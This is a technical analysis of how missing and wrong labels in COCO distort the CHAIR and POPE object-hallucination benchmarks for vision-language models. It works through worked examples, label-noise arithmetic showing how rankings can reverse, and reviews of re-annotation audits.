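# Annotation errors and missing objects in COCO-based tests of object hallucination

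## How COCO labels become the ground truth for hallucination

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text as output. Object hallucination occurs when that output wrongly indicates that an object is in the image, such as a fork next to a plate of broccoli. Two widely used tests measure how often models make this error. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, which checks the objects a model names in a caption. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Researchers still rely on both. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) scores captions with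 CHAIR.

Both tests use code to compare each answer with labels from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset of photographs in which crowd workers marked everyday objects for research on object recognition. No person checks the answer against the picture. Some of the labels are wrong, so the tests can record a correct answer as a hallucination or a hallucination as correct.

### What COCO records

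Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe a collection of 328,000 photographs with 2.5 million labelled objects in *Microsoft COCO*. They picked 91 categories that a four-year-old would recognise and released annotations for 80 of them. The other eleven were too numerous, too rare or too hard to tell apart. For example, "desk" was dropped because it was confused with "dining table". CHAIR and the COCO version of POPE cover only the 80 remaining categories. Neither test counts an invented window as a hallucination, because COCO has no annotations for windows.

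Workers annotated each image in stages. Eight workers first judged whether the image contained anything from each of eleven groups of categories, such as animals or vehicles. If it did, they dragged an icon for each category they saw onto one example of it. If any one of them placed an icon for a category, that category went on to the next stage. Eight workers then marked the individual objects of that category, each marking up to ten, and a single worker outlined each marked object. Three to five others judged the outline. The worker drawing outlines could also report that the image held no such object, which removed a mistaken icon.

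A COCO instance annotation is an outline around one object, with a category name attached. Where objects were packed too densely to separate, as in a crowd of people or a truckload of bananas, workers outlined 10 to 15 of them and painted the rest as one "crowd" region.

The later stages could remove a category from an image but not add one, so a category that all eight first-stage workers missed was never labeled. Lin and colleagues estimate that eight annotators together find over 99% of the categories present.

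CHAIR and POPE use image-level labels, which record only whether a category counts as present anywhere in the picture. A category counts as present if the image has at least one annotation with that category's name, regardless of the size, position or number of objects. A bus that fills the frame and a bus on the horizon produce the same label. A crowd region also counts as presence, though this rarely changes the label, since an image with a crowd region should already have ten or more separate outlines of the same category.

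An image in COCO has 3.5 categories on average, so more than 70 of its 80 image-level labels are "absent". A "present" label is usually based on an outline that one person drew and others checked, while a category is labeled "absent" whenever the image has no outline for it.

### CHAIR

CHAIR stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. The code picks out the words in a caption that name COCO categories and looks up each one in a reference set, the list of objects that count as present in that image. Anything outside the reference set counts as hallucinated. Rohrbach and colleagues define a per-instance and a per-sentence score:

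$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) interprets the per-instance score as the probability that an object in the generated text is a hallucination. The accuracy of that interpretation depends on the accuracy of the reference set.

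The version of the code that Rohrbach and colleagues released counts every mention, so a caption that names the same unlabelled chair three times adds three hallucinations to the numerator. A "sentence" is in practice a whole caption. That made little difference in 2018, when captioning models wrote one line, but *Not Blind but Silenced* prompts models for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens (word fragments), and mentioning a single unlabelled object flags the entire description. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies the same limit to 500 random COCO images, so each flagged caption moves the per-sentence score by 0.2 percentage points.

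The code matches words to categories using a synonym list with one line per category. "Player", "chef" and "kid" map to person, and "sofa" maps to couch. Special rules keep "hot dog" from counting as a dog and "baby elephant" from counting as a person. Some entries are loose. "Scooter" maps to motorcycle, "computer" to laptop, "goat" to sheep and "desk" to dining table, even though COCO's creators had dropped desks to keep them separate from dining tables. This kind of matching introduces its own errors, as Li and colleagues warned.

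The code builds the reference set from two sources: the categories of all instance annotations, and the categories that the synonym list finds in the five captions people wrote for each COCO image. The instructions from Rohrbach and colleagues therefore require both annotation files. They combine the sources because each has gaps. People call a coffee table a "table", but COCO's outlines cover only dining tables, so a model that writes "table" would be marked wrong on the outlines alone. People writing captions leave out much of what is in the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues report that using either source alone gives higher hallucination rates, which they call "practically incorrect".

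*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) defines the ground truth as COCO's segmentation annotations and does not mention the reference captions that the original metric also uses. If an implementation really leaves those captions out, the reference set can lose objects but not gain any. The objects in the model's caption stay the same, so both CHAIR scores rise or stay where they were. Scores from such an implementation are not comparable with scores from the original code, even for identical model captions.

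### POPE

Li and colleagues designed POPE partly because CHAIR scores change with the wording of the prompt. LLaVA, an early open VLM, had a per-instance CHAIR score of 10.5% when they asked it for a short caption and 18.8% when they asked for a brief description. POPE uses yes/no questions, which remove the need to search a caption for objects.

1. Take 500 random images from COCO's validation set that have enough labelled objects. Li and colleagues write "more than 3"; Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, who later relabelled these images by hand, write at least three.
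2. For each image, choose three objects that have a label and put each into the template "Is there a ... in the image?". The correct answer on file is "yes".
3. Choose three objects that have no label and put them into the same template. The answer on file is "no".

POPE has three splits, which differ in how they choose the objects that are unlabelled in an image. The random split draws them at random. The popular split takes the three unlabelled categories that are most frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial split takes the three that most often occur with the labelled objects. Li and colleagues had found that roughly half of the objects models hallucinated in an image came from COCO's ten most frequent categories, and they wanted questions that would elicit these errors.

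Each split has 1,500 "yes" questions and 1,500 "no" questions. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, lists 9,000 questions across the three splits. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a larger version with two more image datasets and 27,000 questions, but Neuhaus and Hein describe the COCO version as the most common. All three splits use the same images and "yes" questions, so one wrong "yes" label counts three times in the total of 9,000, while a wrong "no" label counts once for each split that includes the question.

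The "no" questions all rest on the assumption that an object without a label is absent from the image. As Neuhaus and Hein explain, the justification is that COCO's annotators checked every image for all 80 categories. The assumption is most likely to fail in the adversarial split, which uses categories that usually appear alongside the labelled objects. The annotators are more likely to have missed an object from one of these categories than from a random one, because it is more likely to be in the image.

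The "yes" questions have a different weakness. Li and colleagues collected objects "from segmentations and captions", following CHAIR's code, according to the notes published with their own code. A "yes" label can therefore come from a word in a human caption, even if no annotator outlined the object. Neuhaus and Hein's examples of wrong "yes" labels include a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard labelled as a laptop. The synonym list would produce exactly these labels from the words "scooter" and "computer", but it may not be the cause. Neuhaus and Hein attribute most such errors to a visually similar or related object in the image, and an annotator drawing outlines could have made the same mistake.

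POPE's metrics start from four counts. A true positive (TP) is a "yes" where the label is "yes", and a false positive (FP) is a "yes" where the label is "no", which POPE treats as a hallucination. A true negative (TN) is a "no" where the label is "no", and a false negative (FN) is a "no" where the label is "yes". From these:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

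$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \text{yes rate} = \frac{TP+FP}{\text{all questions}}$$

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that match the labels. Recall is the share of the labelled objects that the model confirms. F1, their harmonic mean, is POPE's main score, but a model can get a fairly high F1 by always answering "yes". On the popular split, an early model called MultiModal-GPT did this and got 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.67%. POPE results should therefore include the yes rate.

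The floor also weakens the argument that POPE is more stable than CHAIR across prompt wordings. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 across four wordings of the question, against 3.22 for CHAIR. But a model that says "yes" to nearly everything will look stable under any wording, and LLaVA said "yes" to about 95% of the random split's questions under the standard wording. All four F1 scores lay between 66.67% and 68.65%.

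Scores also change with the source of the labels. When Li and colleagues replaced COCO's annotations with the output of SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, the adversarial F1 of another model, MiniGPT-4, fell from 71.37% to 62.70%. They attribute the drop to SEEM's finer-grained segmentation, which they think makes the questions harder. Their comparison does not measure how much of the drop comes from errors in either set of labels.

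### Where label and image disagree

The table shows the consequence of each answer, depending on whether the object is in the image and whether COCO labels it as present. For CHAIR, "yes" means naming the object in the caption, and leaving an object out carries no penalty.

| | Object is in the image | Object is not in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Label: present | "Yes" is correct and scores as correct. "No" is an oversight and scores as one. | **Wrongly labelled object.** "Yes" is a hallucination but scores as correct. "No" is correct but scores as an oversight. |
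| Label: absent | **Missed object.** "Yes" is correct but scores as a hallucination. "No" is an oversight but scores as correct. | "Yes" is a hallucination and scores as one. "No" is correct and scores as correct. |

In the lower left cell, a correct answer is scored as a hallucination, and in the upper right cell, a hallucination is scored as correct. In both cells, a model scores better by agreeing with the wrong label. Neuhaus and Hein found wrong labels on 9.3% of POPE's "yes" questions and 1.7% of its "no" questions.

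Some cases are ambiguous. Lin and colleagues observed that even expert annotators often disagree about whether a category is present, sometimes because they define it differently. A teddy bear may or may not be a "bear", and an airport vehicle may or may not be a "car". Only a decision about the definition can settle such cases, and COCO's labels don't apply one consistently. Captions can add to the confusion. CHAIR's code has a separate entry for "teddy bear", but a caption containing "stuffed bear" would add "bear" to the reference set. Neuhaus and Hein gave such questions a third label, "ambiguous", and removed them. The original POPE still has a "yes" or "no" for each one, so an answer based on a different definition is marked wrong.

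### One image through both tests

In an invented example, a photograph of a park shows a child with a kick scooter next to a dog, in front of a bench. A folding chair is just visible behind the bench. The annotators outlined the child, the dog and the bench but missed the chair. One of the human captions mentions a "scooter", and "motorcycle" is added to the reference set because the synonym list maps one word to the other, although there is no motorcycle in the park.

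Suppose POPE's "yes" questions for this image cover person, dog and motorcycle, and its "no" questions cover chair, car and handbag. Model A identifies every object correctly. Model B misses the chair and misidentifies the scooter as a motorcycle.

| Object | In the image? | Label | Model A | Score | Model B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | yes | yes | yes | TP | yes | TP |
| Dog | yes | yes | yes | TP | yes | TP |
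| Motorcycle | no | yes | no | FN | yes | TP |
| Chair | yes | no | yes | FP | no | TN |
| Car | no | no | no | TN | no | TN |
| Handbag | no | no | no | TN | no | TN |

Model A made no mistakes but gets a precision and recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 66.7%, the same F1 as a model that answers "yes" to all six questions. Model B gets an F1 of 100% despite making two mistakes. If the answers were scored against the photograph itself, Model A would get 100% and Model B 66.7%. The yes rate is 50% for both models, so it does not reveal the problem.

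Suppose Model A writes, "A child with a scooter stands beside a dog, and a chair is visible behind the bench." CHAIR's code extracts five objects: person, motorcycle (from "scooter"), dog, chair and bench. Only the chair is outside the reference set, so the per-instance score is 1/5, or 20%, and the caption counts as hallucinated. Model B writes, "A child stands next to a motorcycle and a dog near a bench." All four objects are in the reference set, so Model B scores zero.

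Dropping the human captions from the reference set removes "motorcycle". The code then counts Model B's invented motorcycle as a hallucination, for a per-instance score of 1/4. Model A's score doubles to 2/5 because its "scooter" still maps to motorcycle and now also counts as a hallucination, even though the scooter is in the image.

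## What wrong labels do to the scores: the arithmetic

In the park example, one wrong label of each kind was enough to put the worse model ahead. Across a whole test, the effect depends on how common wrong labels are and how each model answers the mislabeled questions.

Let $a$ be the share of "yes" labels that are wrong and $b$ the share of "no" labels that are wrong. On the adversarial split, Neuhaus and Hein judged 76.9% of the "yes" labels correct, 9.3% wrong and 13.8% ambiguous. For the "no" labels, the figures were 90.5%, 2.2% and 7.3%. Leaving out the ambiguous cases gives:

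$$a = \frac{9.3}{76.9+9.3} \approx 10.8\% \qquad b = \frac{2.2}{90.5+2.2} \approx 2.4\%$$

### Measured recall and measured false positives

A model has four rates of answering "yes", depending on the object:

- $r$ for objects that are in the image and have a label (true recall)
- $f$ for objects that are absent and have no label (the true false-positive rate)
- $u$ for wrongly labelled objects
- $m$ for missed objects

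POPE cannot tell wrongly labelled objects from real ones, or missed objects from absent ones, so it averages over them. Measured recall $r'$ and the measured false-positive rate $f'$ are:

$$r' = (1-a)\,r + a\,u \qquad f' = (1-b)\,f + b\,m$$

Rearranging the first formula gives $r' = r - a(r-u)$, so a model that is better at distinguishing wrongly labelled objects from real ones loses more recall. The second becomes $f' = f + b(m-f)$, so a model gains more false positives if it is better at spotting missed objects. A model that answers "yes" to everything has all four rates at 100%, so the label errors leave its F1 of 66.7% unchanged.

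Other fields have the same problem. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated what happens when classifiers are scored against imperfect reference data. Recall, precision and F1 all shifted, and the size and direction of the shift depended on the kind of error in the reference data and on how common the positive class was.

### The score of a perfect answerer

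A perfect answerer says "yes" to every object that is in the image and "no" to every object that is not. That means $r = m = 1$ and $f = u = 0$. On the unambiguous questions of the adversarial split, its measured recall is $1-a$, or about 89%, and its measured false-positive rate is $b$, or about 2.4%. For every 100 "yes" and 100 "no" questions in the original split, it collects 76.9 true positives, 9.3 false negatives and 2.2 false positives:

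$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 76.9}{2 \times 76.9 + 9.3 + 2.2} \approx 93\%$$

The same calculation gives 94.1% on the random split and 92.8% on the popular split. The three figures are close because the splits share their "yes" questions, where most of the errors are.

A model can only score higher than this by giving some false answers that match wrong labels, such as saying there is a motorcycle when the object is a scooter, or that there is no person when one is standing behind glass. The score alone does not show why the model gives these answers. The model may confuse the same objects as the annotators did, be inclined to say "yes", or have learned COCO's labelling habits. Li and colleagues note that the instruction data for the VLMs of 2023 came mostly from COCO.

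Something similar happens in image classification. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten common test sets were wrong. On the mislabelled examples, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller ones, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt et al. say this happens because the errors are systematic and larger models generalise to them better, which is different from ordinary overfitting.

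Published POPE scores include the ambiguous questions, so they can't be compared directly with the 93%. On the full adversarial split, a perfect answerer would get an F1 of 94.0% if its definitions always agreed with COCO's and 82.5% if they never did. Of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, Ovis2-8B had the best adversarial F1, at 88.3%. It's unclear from that score how much of the remaining 11.7 points the model could gain by recognizing objects more accurately.

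Recall is more informative here. A model that says "yes" to all the correctly labelled and ambiguous "yes" questions, but to none of the wrongly labelled ones, has a recall of 76.9% + 13.8% = 90.7%. Five of the 17 models had a higher recall. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had the highest, 95.9%, so it must have said "yes" to at least 56% of the wrongly labelled questions.

### How label errors can reverse a ranking

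Suppose a cautious model and a liberal model answer the same test, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions. The liberal model says "yes" more readily to every question. The rates in the first four rows are invented, and the rest are calculated from them with $a$ = 10.8% and $b$ = 2.4%.

| | Cautious model | Liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| True recall, $r$ | 95% | 98% |
| True false-positive rate, $f$ | 3% | 10% |
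| "Yes" to wrongly labelled objects, $u$ | 20% | 60% |
| "Yes" to missed objects, $m$ | 70% | 85% |
| **F1 from the true rates** | **96.0%** | **94.2%** |
| Measured recall, $r'$ | 86.9% | 93.9% |
| Measured false-positive rate, $f'$ | 4.6% | 11.8% |
| **F1 on the noisy labels** | **90.8%** | **91.3%** |

The cautious model is better by 1.7 points but appears worse by half a point. Most of the change comes from the wrongly labelled objects. The cautious model rejects 80% of them, and each rejection counts as a miss, so its recall drops by about eight points. The liberal model accepts most of them, so its recall drops by only four points.

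The F1 scores from the true rates describe questions whose labels were correct from the start. Correcting the wrong labels and keeping those questions in the test widens the cautious model's lead, to 94.4% against 90.7%, because the liberal model's "yes" answers to wrongly labelled objects then count as hallucinations.

With balanced classes, F1 equals $2r'/(1+r'+f')$, which puts models in the same order as the simpler ratio $r'/(1+f')$. The label errors therefore reverse the order of a cautious model C and a liberal model L when both of these hold:

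$$\frac{r_C}{1+f_C} > \frac{r_L}{1+f_L} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{r'_C}{1+f'_C} < \frac{r'_L}{1+f'_L}$$

The condition is easier to interpret for accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers in line with the labels. If C is truly more accurate, L overtakes it when:

$$a(u_L - u_C) - b(m_L - m_C) > (1-a)(r_C - r_L) + (1-b)(f_L - f_C)$$

The left side is the liberal model's gain on the questions with wrong labels, and the right side is the cautious model's lead on the questions with correct labels. In the example, the left side is 0.040 and the right side is 0.042, so the cautious model still has the higher accuracy, but its lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.1.

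Reversals are most likely between models with similar true scores but different yes rates. Since $a$ is more than four times $b$, wrong labels usually help the model that answers "yes" more often.

#### Are the invented rates realistic?

Neuhaus and Hein published each model's counts before and after relabelling, and these put limits on $u$ and $m$ for real models. On the random split, PaliGemma-3B, which has a low yes rate, had 11 false positives under the old labels and 34 under the new ones. The increase comes from the roughly 139 wrongly labelled objects whose labels changed to "no". PaliGemma-3B must have answered "yes" for between 23 and 34 of these, or 17% to 24%. The same reasoning gives 56% to 68% for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO. The example's values of 20% and 60% fall within these ranges.

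The example's rates for missed objects, 70% and 85%, are less realistic. Comparing the relabelled random and adversarial splits shows that PaliGemma-3B recognised 24% to 39% of the adversarial split's missed objects, while InternVL2.5-26B-MPO recognised 91% to 97%. With rates of 30% and 95%, both models in the example get an F1 of 91.2%, so the label errors erase the cautious model's lead but don't reverse it.

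### When the order survives

Some label errors lower every score without changing the ranking. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves this for errors that are equally likely on every example and in every class. With two classes and a share $\eta$ of wrong labels, a model with true error rate $e$ has a measured error rate of $e(1-2\eta)+\eta$. If fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the model with the lower true error rate also has the lower measured one. The proof does not apply to POPE, because POPE's "yes" labels are wrong far more often than its "no" labels.

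Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, allow the two error rates to differ. They study data in which a missing label does not prove absence. One of their examples is a laboratory test that finds no activity in a protein, which does not show that the protein has none. Their formulas have the same form as the ones above, with one extra assumption: a model treats mislabelled items like any others of their true class. For POPE, this would mean that a model says "yes" to wrongly labelled objects as rarely as to other absent objects ($u = f$), and to missed objects as often as to other present ones ($m = r$). Subtracting the two formulas then gives:

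$$r' - f' = (1-a-b)(r-f)$$

The gap between recall and the false-positive rate shrinks by the same factor for every model, so a ranking by that gap cannot change. Ranking by the gap is the same as ranking by balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes. A later version of *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) cites a 2015 proof that balanced error is the only measure built from these two rates for which the best classifier stays the best whatever the noise rates. F1 has no such guarantee, but under the assumption the cautious model in the example would still lead on F1, by 89.4% to 88.2%.

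The assumption fails for POPE because its label errors are mostly in hard cases. An object wrongly labelled "motorcycle" is often a scooter, and a model is much more likely to answer "yes" for it than for a random absent object. A person the annotators missed is often small or half hidden and harder to recognise than a labelled one. PaliGemma-3B answered "yes" for at least 17% of the wrongly labelled objects but for less than 1% of the absent objects in the random split.

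This also rules out an easy repair. Jain and colleagues solve their formulas for the true rates, which would allow anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ to correct a published score without looking at an image:

$$r = \frac{(1-b)\,r' - a\,f'}{1-a-b}$$

For the liberal model in the example, the formula gives a true recall of 104%. The correction depends on how each model answered the mislabelled questions, which can't be determined without correct labels for them.

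The amount of label noise needed to change a ranking depends on the models being compared. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting labels in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 image-classification test sets did not change the models' ranking. They then removed correctly labelled examples to raise the proportion of originally mislabelled ones. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the small model ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 after an increase of just 6%.

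### How many reported hallucinations are missed objects

A false positive on POPE is either an invented object or a missed one. Bayes' rule, which turns the rates of "yes" in each group into the make-up of the "yes" answers, gives the share that are missed objects:

$$P(\text{missed} \mid \text{false positive}) = \frac{b\,m}{b\,m + (1-b)\,f}$$

On the popular split, 2.6% of all "no" questions concern missed objects. Suppose a model recognises 70% of them. If its true false-positive rate is 5%, the share is:

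$$\frac{0.026 \times 0.7}{0.026 \times 0.7 + 0.974 \times 0.05} \approx 27\%$$

If the true rate falls to 1%, a fivefold improvement in rejecting absent objects, about 65% of the model's reported hallucinations are correct answers. The table also gives the share for a model that recognises fewer of the missed objects and for the random split, where only 0.3% of "no" questions concern missed objects.

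| True false-positive rate | Popular split, 70% of missed objects recognised | Popular split, 30% recognised | Random split, 70% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 7% | 2% |
| 5% | 27% | 14% | 4% |
| 2% | 48% | 29% | 10% |
| 1% | 65% | 44% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 79% | 62% | 30% |

The share rises in every column because $b\,m$ does not shrink when a model invents fewer objects. For the same reason, a model that invents nothing still has a measured false-positive rate of 1.8% in the 70% column for the popular split. Halving the true rate from 2% to 1% lowers the measured rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so a method that removes half of the hallucinations appears to remove about a quarter.

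PaliGemma answered "yes" to 137 of POPE's 4,500 "no" questions. *DASH* (2025), a paper on systematic hallucinations in VLMs, rechecked the image for each one. The object was there in 35 cases (25.5%), and the correct answer was ambiguous in 31 (22.6%). The other 71, about half, were clear hallucinations.

Without the ambiguous cases, missed objects make up 33% of the false positives. For a model with PaliGemma's true false-positive rate, about 1.7%, the formula gives 43% if the model recognises 70% of missed objects and 33% if it recognises about 45%. The comparison is rough because it combines the counts in *DASH* with Neuhaus and Hein's estimate of $b$, which comes from a separate round of labelling. But like the limits calculated earlier, it suggests that 70% is too high for this model.

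### Why choosing objects by co-occurrence also selects missed ones

So far $b$ has been a single number, but it differs between categories. Suppose that a share $s$ of similar images have a label for some category, and that annotators overlook the category in a share $q$ of the images that contain it. If the existing labels are correct, the probability that the object is present in an image without the label is:

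$$b = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{s}{1-s}$$

The first factor describes the annotators and the second describes how common the object is in such scenes. Even if annotators are equally careful about every category, $b$ is higher for categories with a high $s$, which POPE's adversarial split favours.

An image from *CONCOR* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be. Chen, Li and colleagues built multiple-choice questions from COCO images to test decoding methods that aim to reduce hallucination. They picked some of the absent objects by co-occurrence, much as POPE does. For an image with labels for a backpack, a book, a cell phone and a knife, their procedure chose "person" as the strongly co-occurring absent object, because 90% of the COCO images with a labelled backpack also have a labelled person. It chose "zebra", which appears in 0.1% of backpack images, as the unrelated object.

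If annotators overlook 1% of the objects in each category, the formula gives a 9.5% chance that a backpack image contains an unlabelled person and about a 0.001% chance that it contains an unlabelled zebra. The estimate for the person depends heavily on which labels it uses. The co-occurrence of "person" averaged over all four labelled objects is 66%, which lowers the chance to about 2%.

The example shows the selection pressure, but not that this particular image contains a person. The annotators looked for people in it and recorded none, and only rechecking the photograph would show whether they were right.

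Neuhaus and Hein's error rates partly fit this account. Missed objects account for 0.3% of the "no" questions in the random split, 2.6% in the popular split and 2.2% in the adversarial split. Choosing objects by overall frequency evidently picks missed ones about as often as choosing by co-occurrence, which makes sense because a category that is common everywhere also has a high $s$ in most scenes. Ambiguous "no" questions are most common in the adversarial split, at 7.3%, compared with 4.4% in the popular split and 1.3% in the random split.

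Missing labels can also produce the same effect as a known cause of hallucination. When Li and colleagues examined captions of images containing a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten categories that most often appear with dining tables. They concluded that models invent objects that fit the scene. A model that correctly names objects the annotators missed would show the same pattern, because those objects also tend to fit the scene. Missed objects probably explain little of that result, because the models of 2023 hallucinated so often, but they could explain much of a similar result for a model with a true false-positive rate near 1%.

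## Audits of the COCO annotations

The backpack example assumed that annotators overlook 1% of the objects in each category. COCO's creators found a similar figure in 2014, when they checked how well their crowd workers identified the categories in an image. Later work on hallucination has relied on that figure, although it covers only the first stage of annotation.

### The creators' estimate

To check the crowd workers' labels, seven of the COCO paper's co-authors labelled the categories in a set of images as experts. A category counted as present if most of the seven marked it. Lin and colleagues then pooled the answers of one to ten crowd workers and counted a category as found if any of them had marked it. Eight workers together had higher recall than any single expert, and recall levelled off at nine or ten workers.

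They also calculate that if each worker has at least a 50% chance of marking a category, and the workers miss it independently, the chance that all eight miss it is at most $0.5^8$, or about 0.4%. Their estimate of over 99% recall for eight workers is based on how recall rose as they added workers.

The calculation covers only unambiguous objects that a worker is more likely than not to mark. If a single worker marks an object with probability $p$, the chance that all eight miss it is $(1-p)^8$, which is 17% when $p$ is 20% and 43% when $p$ is 10%. The comparison with experts may leave out such objects. If only three of the seven experts noticed a distant chair, the chair counted as absent, and missing it did not lower the crowd workers' recall.

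The 99% estimate also leaves out categories that the worker drawing the outlines later rejected. If that worker was wrong, the category could be missing from the image's annotations without lowering the estimate.

### The 99% figure in THRONE

*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies Lin and colleagues' estimate of about 99% image-level recall to COCO's finished labels. THRONE is a hallucination test that asks a VLM to describe an image in detail, then uses language models to decide which of COCO's 80 categories are present according to the description. Kaul and colleagues write that a proper test requires knowing "with certainty" which categories are absent, and they chose COCO partly for its high recall. They explain that the annotators may not have outlined every book in an image, but should have outlined at least one.

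At a recall of 99%, only about one "absent" label in 2,200 would be wrong. Images have an average of 3.5 labelled categories, so the annotators would have overlooked about 0.035 categories per image, out of the 76.5 labelled "absent".

Neuhaus and Hein's figure of 0.3% for POPE's random split corresponds to a recall of roughly 94%. The random split is the right comparison because it draws from the "absent" labels without favouring common categories. But 0.3% of 1,500 questions is only four or five, so the recall estimate could easily be off by several points.

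Whether the annotators' recall was 99% or 94% matters more for models with few false positives. Kaul and colleagues ran an extended POPE that asks about all 80 categories in each of the 5,000 images in COCO's 2017 validation set. LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 58.7% and a recall of 85.7%, which implies about 10,500 false positives if these images also have 3.5 categories on average. Missed objects could account for at most 180 of these if the annotators' recall was 99%, and at most 1,150, or 11%, if it was 94%. Either way, most of the false positives have another cause. For a model with a tenth as many false positives, missed objects could account for at most 17% of them if the annotators' recall was 99%, but for all of them if it was 94%.

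### Annotating the images again

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowd workers annotate the same 5,000 images again. The work had three stages:

1. **Keypoints.** For each image and each category, annotators clicked on every object that might belong to the category, even if they were unsure. Three annotators did this in turn. Each saw the existing points and added any that were missing.
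2. **Boxes.** Two annotators in turn drew or corrected a box around each marked object.
3. **Class votes.** At least 11 annotators said which category the object in the box belonged to, or answered "can't solve".

Experts then looked for remaining omissions and removed duplicates. An object was included in the new annotations if one category had more than half of the votes, after a correction for annotators' tendency to accept the category suggested to them. Of 56,067 boxes, 4,580 did not qualify. The correction was largest for kitchen objects. For these objects, the suggested category received an average of 90% of the votes when annotators saw the suggestion and 73% when they did not. The correction lowered the 90% only to 81%, so some kitchen objects may still have qualified too easily.

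In the first stage, the new annotators checked for absent categories more thoroughly than COCO's workers had in 2014. A COCO worker who saw no food in an image could skip all the food categories at once, but the new annotators looked for apples, carrots and each of the other categories separately. This took 1.2 million checks averaging 2.5 seconds each, or about 830 hours.

The expert review was less useful for finding new categories in an image. Penquitt and colleagues limited it to images with an original annotation or a new keypoint. If they applied this rule to each category separately, as their description suggests, the experts never looked for chairs in images where nobody had marked one.

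#### How many objects were missing

The new annotations contain 40% more objects than the original ones. To estimate how many were still missing, three experts divided 600 random images among themselves and looked for objects without a box.

| | Original annotations | New annotations | New annotations plus accepted original boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 36,781 | 51,487 | 53,040 |
| Share of objects missed | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

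The last column includes corrections for objects missing from the new annotations. Penquitt and colleagues reviewed the 3,057 original boxes that had no counterpart in the new set. They accepted 2,037 as objects that belonged in the dataset and rejected 1,020. Five annotators then voted on the category of each accepted box, and 1,553 boxes had a clear enough majority to be usable.

The miss rate and the 40% increase are hard to reconcile. If the original annotations lacked 13.1% of all objects, adding every missing object would increase the total by only 15%. The experts counted 4,666 objects in their 600 images, or 7.8 per image, while the new annotations have 10.3 per image. Penquitt and colleagues write that the experts considered all visible objects, but the experts probably did not count every item in a dense pile separately.

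#### What kinds of errors there were

To classify the errors, Penquitt and colleagues matched old and new boxes by their overlap, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. They counted a new box as missing from the original annotations if its overlap with every original box was at most 0.1. They also applied a stricter rule that kept only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a score of at least 80% for their category.

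| Error in the original annotations | All objects | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 16,219 | 2,685 |
| Misaligned box | 7,736 | 3,497 |
| Wrong category | 254 | 98 |

Size explains most of the drop in missing boxes. About 80% of the 16,219 objects are less than 40 pixels tall, and more than half are under 25. Raising the required score without a size limit still leaves 11,855 objects. Other objects were partly hidden or belonged to one of COCO's crowd regions. The new annotators marked the individuals inside these regions. Many of the "missing" boxes therefore result from a different rule for annotating groups.

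Some of the errors counted as misaligned boxes are missing boxes. An unlabelled chair can be counted as misaligned if its box overlaps a table's box by more than 0.1.

#### Which categories changed

The first five categories below account for 78% of the net increase. The other three are examples of categories that shrank.

| Category | Original | New | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 11,004 | 16,667 | +51.5% |
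| Book | 1,161 | 3,218 | +177.2% |
| Carrot | 371 | 2,039 | +449.6% |
| Chair | 1,791 | 2,892 | +61.5% |
| Apple | 239 | 1,186 | +396.2% |
| Bowl | 626 | 459 | −26.7% |
| TV | 288 | 172 | −40.3% |
| Hot dog | 127 | 54 | −57.5% |

Carrots, apples and books tend to appear in piles or on shelves. For a shelf of books, COCO's annotators often outlined only a few or drew one coarse region around the group, while the new annotators boxed each book.

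The decreases are harder to interpret. Penquitt and colleagues attribute them mainly to inconsistent criteria and ambiguous objects. Objects with no majority category were dropped, even if they were present. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling policy for COCO, so they wrote their own after inspecting the annotations. COCO's TV category includes computer monitors, as Kaul and colleagues point out, so a difference in definitions could explain part of the fall in TVs. If so, a VLM that calls a monitor a "TV" would be correct under COCO's labels but wrong under the new ones.

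### From missing objects to missing categories

A missing label affects POPE and CHAIR if the object, such as a chair, is the only one of its kind in the image and no human caption mentions it. Leaving a twelfth book on a shelf unlabelled has no effect, because the labels on the other eleven already mark "book" as present.

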